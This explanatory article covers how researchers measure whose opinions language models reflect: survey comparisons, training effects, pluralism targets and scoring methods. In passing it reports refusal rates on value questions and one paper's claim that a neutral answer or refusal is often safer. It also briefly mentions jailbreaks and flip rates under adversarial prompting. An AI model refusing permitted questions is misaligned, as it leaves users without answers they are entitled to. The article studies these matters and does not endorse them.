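# Measuring whose preferences language models reflect across cultures and under adversarial prompting

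## What it means for a language model to reflect someone's preferences

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People ask these models questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether divorce is wrong, whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, or which of two countries was in the right in a border clash. The models' answers are closer to some people's views than to others'. Since the early 2020s, researchers have measured that closeness by giving models the questionnaires that pollsters give to people and comparing the two sets of answers. Related work tests whether users can get a model to change its answers or to help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

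Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries whether they personally considered each of nine behaviours, including gambling, morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the share of each answer by country. The table compares the answers on gambling in two countries with those of an invented model asked the same question a hundred times.

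| Gambling | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| Indonesia | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| Invented model | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Each row is an opinion distribution, meaning the share of people, or of a model's answers, that falls on each option. (Australia's adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Matching Indonesia's row would require changing 49 of the model's hundred answers, while matching Australia's would require changing seven or eight. The model reflects Australia more than Indonesia only in this sense. The claim is also relative, since Spain's row, at 25, 40 and 32 per cent, is about as close to the model's as Australia's is. To calculate a match score, researchers make a comparison of this kind on every question in a survey and average the results into one number, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

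Language models' answers are often much less varied than people's. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, which introduced the GlobalOpinionQA question set, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. On a question like this, a model's answers may be closer to Americans' than to Russians' without resembling either.

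Here, a model's "opinion" means a pattern in its outputs, not a belief. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced the OpinionQA question set. In it, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity. They think models have no opinions of their own and reflect those of the people who helped make them. They also warn against treating matching people's opinions closely as a goal in itself. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and developers should not want to match some views that people hold, such as racist ones.

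### How training shapes the answers

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. This phase usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It then moves to preference optimisation, in which raters pick the better of two responses and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Some developers also use written principles in training, as Anthropic does with Constitutional AI.

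Any of these can bias the answers. The model that Durmus and colleagues studied had learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its responses were North American, but some of its written principles encouraged perspectives from outside the United States. Its default answers, given when the prompt included nothing about who was asking or whom to speak for, were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. To find out which of these influences was responsible, researchers have to compare models before and after a stage of training, because they cannot tell from the finished model alone.

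Santurkar and colleagues compared base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with versions tuned on human feedback, and found that the tuned models were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) extended the comparison to seven labs in three countries. They tested seven small open-weight models, each in a base and a post-trained version. They gave each model short accounts of a clash between two countries, swapped the countries' names and roles, and asked which side had acted more justifiably and which less. Six of the seven base models were near neutral. After post-training, the models from all three Western labs moved against China, and those from three of the four Chinese labs moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from no measurable preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

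The title of that paper claims more than results from seven models can support. Chance could produce a result of six out of seven (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal.

Within post-training, the example answers used in fine-tuning seem to matter most. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used 550 questions on eleven contested topics to track the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same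 model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, did not change the probability of a neutral stance but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Preference optimisation afterwards usually had a smaller effect, though one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses mostly express the same values. When they built pairs that differed in stance, preference optimisation could reshape the models' stances.

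What happens when the training examples themselves lean one way? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They wrote eleven training sets in which the first group's answer appeared in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. After training they counted the questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, $n_1$, and the second group's, $n_2$, and computed

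$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

An agreement score of 0.5 means no lean. Suppose 70% of the training examples have the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives that answer on 90 of 100 questions. Its agreement score is 0.9, which exaggerates the lean of its data by 0.2. All three models in the main experiments exaggerated the lean of their data on reworded versions of questions from training. The lean carried over more weakly to questions that training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores fell close to the proportion in the data.

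Such a lean can persist through further training, depending on the method. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples removed it, but direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of responses, changed it little when the pairs were balanced. The models had seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

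Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions, and refusal rates vary by model and by question. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models value questions twenty times each. Mistral Large refused 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8%. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused to answer the two most value-laden items in its questionnaire, and that AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused to answer on national pride. Dropping the refused questions therefore removes the items on which countries differ most, but keeping them requires deciding how to score a refusal. Santurkar and colleagues hold that a refusal also conveys an opinion to the user, but it is not one of the ordinary answer options.

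### The surveys and scales

Most studies take their questions, and the human answers they use for comparison, from a few sources. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies, gives representative national samples a standard questionnaire on family, religion, work and politics. Its eighth wave started in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, but most comparisons with language models use the seventh, which dates from 2017 to 2022. Pew runs the Global Attitudes surveys, the source of the gambling figures, and the American Trends Panel, from which OpinionQA takes its questions.

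According to *About ESS*, the European Social Survey draws new samples every two years in more than thirty nations and covers attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. Wightman and colleagues chose it partly because the World Values Survey's questions and published results are probably in models' training text.

Hofstede's dimensions and Schwartz's values come from theories of culture and motivation. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores countries from roughly 0 to 100 on six dimensions, including individualism (the extent to which people feel independent of larger groups) and power distance (the extent to which the less powerful accept that power is unequal). The scores describe countries, not individuals, and Hofstede compares maps of the scores to rough climate maps. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory starts from the individual. It names ten basic values, such as security,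 achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Respondents read short portraits of fictional people and say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey includes 21 of these portraits.

Many survey questions use a Likert scale, an ordered set of options such as "agree strongly", "agree", "neither", "disagree" and "disagree strongly". Researchers number the options from 1 to 5 to measure the distance between two answers. This method assumes that every step is equally long. Wightman and colleagues state this assumption openly, but the scale itself gives no way to check it. The answers to the gambling question cannot be numbered this way, because "not a moral issue" is not a point further along the scale from "unacceptable".

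The term WEIRD, used throughout this literature, comes from Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), which criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about human psychology from samples drawn entirely from Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic societies. Work on language models uses it to describe the recurrent finding that models' responses tend to be closer to those of people from such societies. In Wightman and colleagues' data, the ten models were on average closest to respondents in Sweden and furthest from those in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the whole survey, they were closer to richer and better-educated respondents. The pattern has exceptions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' responses to personal dilemmas with World Values Survey data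 from ten countries. Overall, the models' responses were more individualist than those of the survey respondents, with the largest difference in Nigeria, but in Japan they were less individualist.

### Four measurements that can disagree

A claim that a model reflects someone's preferences may rest on any of four measurements. The gambling table illustrates one of them, the match between a model's default answers and those of a population. This measurement describes how a set of answers is distributed, and it is meaningful only if the comparison population is specified.

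Researchers can instead show people two responses to the same request and ask which one they prefer. The share of comparisons that a response or a model wins is its win rate. If two answers about gambling take the same moral position, an Australian and an Indonesian might both pick the clearer one, even if only one of them agrees with that position. Bhatia and colleagues found near-identical values in chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that paired responses in the standard datasets usually differ little in the values they express. A high win rate in Indonesia is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's opinions resemble Indonesian ones. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) likewise point out that training a model towards one broadly acceptable response does not make it represent the range of views in a population,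 or how common each view is.

A model may call gambling unacceptable in a questionnaire and then suggest a casino to a user planning a weekend. The difference between the values a model states and the choices it makes in concrete cases is called its value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that stated values and actions agreed at rates mostly below 0.25 for models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, and at 0.653 for the best performer, GPT-4o-mini. Those models are long out of date, so the figures can't be applied to current ones, but they show that a questionnaire alone is not enough to determine how a model will act.

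The remaining measurement is how easily a model's answers change. An adversarial prompt is one that a user writes to make a model abandon a stance or a safety rule, and a jailbreak is an adversarial prompt meant to get a harmful answer. For stances, researchers report the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model changes its position. For harmful requests, they report attack and defence success rates. A model could match Australian views closely but change its answers at the first objection, or it could hold to a view that almost nobody shares. Liu and colleagues found that models with the same political lean can differ in stability. Among their Llama models that had gone through three stages of training and ended on the Republican side, those that had leaned Republican from the first stage flipped on 1% of questions under an intervention called Override, while those that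 had started out neutral flipped on 15%. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models across ten countries and found that models that are good at blocking jailbreaks are not always culturally aware.

Measuring conduct or resistance often means reading thousands of free-text responses. Researchers usually do this with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' responses. They need to check its verdicts against human ones. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to label stances and agreed with its labels in 92% of a sample of 100. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses to jailbreak prompts. At that level of agreement, a gap of a few points between two models may come from the grading.

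## Choosing whose views to compare the model with

Before questioning a model, researchers have to decide what a good result would look like and whose answers to compare the model's with. Wu and Bodhwani's survey found that papers often treat these decisions as one. The same model answers can then count as a good match in one paper and a poor match in another.

### Three possible targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways a model could be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values.

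Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. A model matched to Australia would call gambling acceptable about a quarter of the time and unacceptable about a third of the time. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in population $g$ who give it. The human side is itself an estimate, because a survey reaches only a sample. This target suits researchers who use a model to pilot a questionnaire or simulate a population. It suits a chatbot less well, since a user who asks once about gambling would get one answer drawn by lot.

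Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully for whichever group or outlook the prompt names. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is trained so heavily towards one outlook that it cannot adopt another, it is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. Someone still has to decide which outlooks to allow, and using a broad label such as a nationality encourages stereotyping.

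Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. If researchers draw the window badly, the model gives fringe positions the same standing as serious ones. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair two measures. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model presents, then

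$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people hold three views on gambling, and a response presents four views, including two of those three. The response's coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. Adding more views at random might raise the coverage but would usually lower the validity.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 participants, representative of the US population, to rate how well responses from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. They then grouped the participants by their ratings and measured coverage as the share of groups that found a response representative enough. Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means every group felt represented. Coverage also depends on what the model is told about the user. *Evaluating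 Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compares models' free-form responses with those of crowds, reports that models covered fewer views once a user's belief was revealed.

Meeting one of these targets is no evidence that a model meets another. For example, a model could reproduce Australia's distribution exactly across many responses while giving only one view in each. Most research concerns the distributional and steerable targets. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by target and comparison group, counting some papers more than once. Of the 38 entries, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. None of the four Overton entries reported results by country, so there is very little evidence on whether models cover the range of views in a country such as Indonesia as well as they cover the range in the United States.

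### Why one model cannot match everyone

A model with a single set of default answers cannot match two populations that disagree. On the gambling question, turning Australia's answers into Indonesia's would mean changing about 56 in every hundred. If $d$ stands for the number of answers that would have to change, then for any model $M$

$$d(M, \text{Australia}) + d(M, \text{Indonesia}) \ge d(\text{Australia}, \text{Indonesia}) \approx 56$$

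The invented model in the opening table is already at this limit, seven or eight answers away from Australia and 49 from Indonesia. A compromise model that treated the countries equally would be about 28 answers away from each. It would call gambling acceptable 14% of the time, unacceptable 61% and not a moral issue 25%, which doesn't match the spread of opinion in either country.

Steering avoids the limit because the model can answer differently for each population named in the prompt. The conflict returns when the prompt names no population, and most people's chatbot prompts don't name one. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open.

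Developers could settle on one answer by a vote, but the choice of voting rule will favour some people over others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet every one of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking should put A above B. Another is that the order of A and B should not depend on how people rank C. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves similar results for a setting closer to AI training, in which the developer hears from only a sample of people.

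Some researchers reject the idea that a model should mirror a population's views at all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a neutral answer, or a refusal if necessary, as often safer, but acknowledges that an answer that looks neutral may still frame the issue in a biased way.

### When a majority view conflicts with a right

The case for matching begins with the fact that a model will lean towards somebody's views even if nobody chose them. Sorensen and colleagues argue that training a model towards an average preference treats real disagreement as noise. They add that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on systems that share one outlook.

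They also concede the main objection, that a model matching a population's frequencies will repeat a harmful view as often as people hold it. They suggest first deciding which answers are reasonable and matching frequencies only within that set, but this leaves the difficult decision to whoever defines "reasonable". Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, raise the same problem with their own scores for the Middle East and North Africa, where a model that matches majority opinion may reproduce harmful attitudes to gender roles. They ask whether models should follow the majority or a standard such as universal human rights, and they present their scores as a diagnosis, not as a goal.

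*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train models for competence, subject to a floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow variation only above that floor. Their best argument is that people's choices often conflict with what they say they want. Users say they value honesty, but their ratings reward agreement more reliably than correction. Bribery is another example. A model matched to a place where informal payments are normal would come under pressure to help users arrange them, which the floor rules out. But the floor does not include human rights as such, so it does not by itself determine what a model should do where the majority and the law both restrict a right.

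Researchers can compare models with a rights document instead of a population. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) did this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. For each of 24 articles, the scenarios include a mild and a severe restriction, both set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. Machine translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models responded, and each response received a score from 1 (strongly reject the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

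All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. However, two of the three rights they protected least, property and freedom of movement, are political and civil rights. They protected freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law the most. They accepted severe restrictions more often after a natural disaster than during civil unrest, and least often in normal times.

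Some models' scores varied greatly by language. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, and most models endorsed more restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Samway and colleagues also told models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two roles, on a scale with a four-point range. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no instruction and close to 5 as a defender of government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 in that role.

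These numbers are not error rates, because rights can conflict with each other, as freedom of expression does with privacy, and endorsing a limit is sometimes defensible. The human comparison used only four annotators and 20 scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the annotators when choosing a number from 1 to 5, but nine did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine accepted more restrictions than the annotators had. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios and also graded the paragraphs. Two people who labelled 100 of the responses gave the same score to 56% of them and came within one point of each other on 95%, so small differences between models mean little. Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that comparing models with a rights standard instead of the majority's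 views would not by itself produce a stable measurement, since the same model can appear to protect a right in one language and accept limits on it in another.

### What a country average can hide

Most studies that compare models with people do so by country. Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show how national averages can hide large errors. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The national average is 50% for both the people and the model, so they match perfectly, although the model is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

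Dividing respondents into smaller groups exposes such errors but leaves fewer people in each group. A survey of a thousand people in a country may include only a few religious women under 25. If those few are unusual, a model may appear to misrepresent the whole group when it differs only from them.

Whether countries are the right unit also depends on a dispute among psychologists, which Wightman and colleagues review. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Greenfield added in 2014 that this is to be expected if people's values adapt to local social conditions. But Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations strongly influence their residents' values, more than demographic differences within a country or a shared world religion do. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, a ranking of countries by closeness to a model leaves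 out most of the differences in people's values.

### The Ghent study

In a study of August 2026, Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University tested how much country matters for match scores. They took 47 questions on values and opinions from the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Three of the questions have three alternative wordings each, which brings the total to 53 items. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek these items in English and used each model's most frequent answer over twenty runs. The main analysis leaves out eight items that at least one model refused every time, including where one stands between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

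Each respondent then received a match score from 0 to 1 with each model, based on how far apart their answers were on the scale. Averaged over all respondents, the scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences between these averages are hard to interpret because a model that often picks the middle option is never very far from anyone. The averages are also unstable. When the researchers allowed for variation in the models' answers, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 widened from 0.608–0.609 to 0.594–0.650. The gaps between groups of respondents, which are the study's main result, barely changed.

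| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in match score |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Most comfortable on household income | Least comfortable on household income | 0.0385 |
| Women | Men | 0.0095 |

Muslims were the social group furthest below the average, at −0.035, and religious people in general scored lower than non-religious people. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's to doctorate holders. People with higher incomes and people who grew up without money troubles were also closer to the models. But the models did not reflect only urban, well-connected people. People living on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, and both those who spent the least time online and those who spent the most scored above average.

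None of these gaps is large. Even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step on a five-point question. The country gap is also bound to look wide next to the others, because the extremes of 30 countries are usually further apart than those of a few income levels.

Sweden might be closer to the models only because it has more graduates and more Protestants. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up as the whole sample. A respondent whose profile was common across the survey but rare in their own country counted for more. If social make-up explained the country gaps, the country averages should have moved closer together, but their standard deviation fell by only 0.0003 to 0.0025, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The test is imperfect because reweighting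 left some imbalance between countries, especially in religious denomination, the characteristic with the widest gap.

The researchers also measured how well they could predict an individual's match score. Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation, at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). Country is therefore worth including in these comparisons, but a ranking of countries omits the variation between people in the same country, which is at least 72% of the total.

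The result changed when the researchers kept only the 21 portraits based on Schwartz's theory of values. Country then explained much less for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, both in absolute terms and relative to social characteristics. Country explained much more than social characteristics only for Claude Opus 4.6. The result probably changed because of what the questions cover. The full set includes questions about adoption by gay couples, European unification and trust in the United Nations, on which people's answers may follow their country's politics and media. For the portraits, respondents say whether they resemble a person who values tradition or likes surprises, and people who disagree about politics can give the same answers.

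The data therefore give some support to both sides of the psychologists' dispute, as Wightman and colleagues acknowledge. The meaning of a claim that a model is closer to one country's "values" depends on whether the questions were about abstract priorities or political issues.

### Whether a question means the same everywhere

All these comparisons assume that people in different countries understand a question and use the answer scale in the same way. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance and test it at several levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together around the same underlying value in each country. Metric invariance means that each question is also tied to that value equally strongly in every country. Comparing countries' average answers requires a further level, scalar invariance, where people who hold a value equally strongly give the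 same answer on average wherever they live.

Suppose people in two countries care equally about tradition, but those in one tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. A model that answers "somewhat like me" will match that country better, and a researcher may mistake the difference in answering style for a difference in values. Wightman and colleagues checked for this by relating match scores to how extreme each respondent's answers were. They concluded that answering style could not explain their main findings, though it may contribute to some of the gaps between groups.

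Their choice of survey helps too. They cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Studies of the Schwartz portraits in the European Social Survey found metric invariance, which is better but still not enough to compare averages. Careful translation cannot solve this problem, because a faithfully translated question can still mean something different to people in another country. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as a first language, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), and the latest wave has more than 50 translations. The lack of invariance is worst for comparisons between Western countries and the rest of the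 world, which attract the most interest.

### Whether the model has already seen the survey

Wightman and colleagues avoided the World Values Survey partly because of contamination, since its questions and results have probably appeared in models' training data. Developers sometimes train models on the survey deliberately. *CultureLLM* (2024) rewrote 50 of its questions as training material for culturally adapted models, and testing such a model on the same survey would partly measure memorization. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also cites earlier work in which training on the survey made cultures look more alike and damaged factual knowledge.

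Contamination probably matters most when a prompt tells the model to answer as a Nigerian or a Swede, because the model can then repeat a published result. The direction in which it would shift default answers is less clear. Newer data reduce the risk but don't remove it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses only the 2016 to 2024 waves of the US General Social Survey for this reason and calls the protection partial. The Ghent study has the same limitation, because its respondents answered in 2023 and 2024 but the Schwartz portraits also appeared in earlier waves. Wightman and colleagues do not estimate how much contamination changes a score.

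### Alternatives to general surveys

Researchers who want better coverage of one region can add a regional survey. Zahraei and Asgari did this in MENAValues, a set of 864 questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It combines 291 questions from the World Values Survey with 573 from the 2022 Arab Opinion Index, a survey of 14 Arab countries. They tested seven models, including two built for Arabic. When the models answered without reasoning first, their average match scores ranged from 69% to 76%. Llama 3.1 scored highest, and the two Arabic models scored 71% and 73%. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers differed greatly from those they gave for any of the 16 countries.

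The benchmark's 16 countries have very similar opinion distributions, with pairs of countries scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity. A good match with Jordan is therefore weak evidence that a model represents Jordanians in particular. For the main score, Zahraei and Asgari reduce each country's responses to the majority or average answer, although they keep the full distributions for other analyses.

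Other benchmarks don't use respondents. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses model-written reference answers sorted by a UNESCO list of cultural domains, so a high score cannot show that a model matches any population. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaVAB, which takes the national values of China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany from the news. Its Chinese sources include the People's Daily and the foreign ministry's website, and its American sources are CNN and the New York Times. GPT-4 extracts statements of value from the articles and writes an opposite for each, and the benchmark tests whether a model prefers the original.

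News is plentiful and more current than a survey wave, but it records what editors and officials publish. NaVAB also removes disagreement on purpose. Its Conflict Reduction procedure finds contradictory statements and deletes those that depart from a source's dominant position, so a model cannot get credit for representing a minority view. For statements quoted in the news, GPT-4 preferred the original in 84% to 93% of multiple-choice cases for all five nations, which suggests that the nations differ on few of the statements. When models answered freely and a GPT model judged which statement the answer was closer to, the rates fell by about half. Shi and colleagues regard both methods as reliable because the pattern across models and nations stayed similar. That similarity may support a ranking of models, but it leaves unclear how often any of them agrees with a nation's press.

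## Getting answers from the model and scoring the match

Most match scores come from a procedure that Santurkar and colleagues introduced with OpinionQA in 2023. They asked a model each survey question, turned its output into an opinion distribution, set refusals aside, scored the distribution against people's answers, and averaged the scores over the questions. Later researchers have changed almost every step, so a score of 0.8 in one paper may mean something different from 0.8 in another.

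The human distribution is easier to obtain than the model's. Each respondent chooses one option, and researchers add up the choices using the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. A model has no sample of respondents, and researchers disagree about the best way to get a distribution from it.

### Token probabilities

Santurkar and colleagues presented each question as multiple choice, with lettered options, and ended the prompt where the answer should begin. At that point a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives A 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, its opinion distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%.

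This takes one query per question and involves no sampling error. But in that example, rescaling hides the fact that half the probability was on tokens that are not answers. In OpinionQA, the answer letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, which Santurkar and colleagues considered reasonable. Companies also limit how many token probabilities researchers can see. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens and AI21's only ten, so the researchers had to use an upper bound for the probability of any missing letter. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the researchers could get at most 20 token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they sampled answers repeatedly instead.

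A more serious problem is that the first token may not match the answer the model writes. A chat model may begin its reply with "As an AI model I cannot", in which case the probabilities of the letters describe an answer it would not have given. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two and found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, especially on sensitive topics where refusal was likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were about equally robust for only one of the models tested, a Mistral model whose first token matched its text.

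### Repeated sampling

The alternative is to ask the same question many times, read the replies and map each one to an option. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) gives the usual estimate, which in words is

$$P_M(c) = \frac{\text{replies that match option } c}{\text{replies that match any option}}$$

Sampling a model's answers measures what a user would read, but it requires many replies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used 500 replies to each of 193 questions from each of 21 models, or about two million in total. Smaller samples are noisy. With 20 replies, a model that picks an option half the time will often appear to pick it 40% or 60% of the time.

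The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so twenty runs give nearly the same reply. Raising the temperature does not necessarily make the replies vary the way people's answers do.

Each reply also has to be mapped to an answer. Wightman and colleagues, in the Ghent study, used fixed rules that were right for 97.6% of 127 hand-checked replies, though the task was fairly easy because the prompt asked for a number. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had the models answer as if in an interview, without showing them any options, and used an LLM judge to assign each reply to a survey category. Leaving out the options removes any preference for a particular letter or position, but the judge's agreement with an expert was only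 moderate to good (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Asking the model for percentages

Researchers can also ask the model to write down a distribution, such as "A 40%, B 35%, C 25%", instead of choosing an answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared this method with token probabilities and with having the model write out 30 answers in a row. In a test using a biased coin, where the correct distribution is known, the token probabilities were badly calibrated, while the other two methods came much closer.

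Models also usually match surveys better when they state percentages than when they give single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the US General Social Survey, it was 0.011 to 0.023 for stated distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. The gap was wider on the World Values Survey, with 0.037 to 0.046 for stated distributions and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. Current models are very good at this task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted groups' answers in recent opinion surveys with an average error of about 0.06, so about six answers in a hundred would have to change to match the real ones.

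A model can describe people's preferences accurately without reflecting them in its own answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked for a single travel destination, and the replies named very few places at both low and high temperature. When they asked for a distribution, one reply covered 34 or 35 destinations.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the same gap on the World Values Survey by prompting three open-weight models to answer for particular countries. The stated distributions scored between 0.843 and 0.875, and the token probabilities between 0.765 and 0.804. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer, but the stated distributions scored higher because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. On 37% of the questions, the top answer in the stated distribution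 differed from the answer the model would give. When the prompt named no country, the top answers agreed on only 56% to 68% of questions.

A high score for stated percentages may therefore describe an answer that no user would see. Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the error against human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%. The weighted average is useful for simulating a survey, but it is neither what the model writes nor what it estimates. Sampled text is the most direct evidence of whose views users encounter, while stated percentages are better suited to predicting a poll.

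### What happens to refusals

The denominator in the sampling formula excludes replies that match no option, so a model that mostly declines to answer can look like an excellent match. Suppose researchers ask a model about gambling 100 times. It answers "acceptable" 10 times, "unacceptable" 13 times and "not a moral issue" 17 times, and refuses 60 times. Without the refusals, the shares are 25%, 32.5% and 42.5%, almost exactly Australia's distribution. If refusal counts as a fourth option that no Australian chose, the Jensen-Shannon score described below falls from above 0.99 to 0.37.

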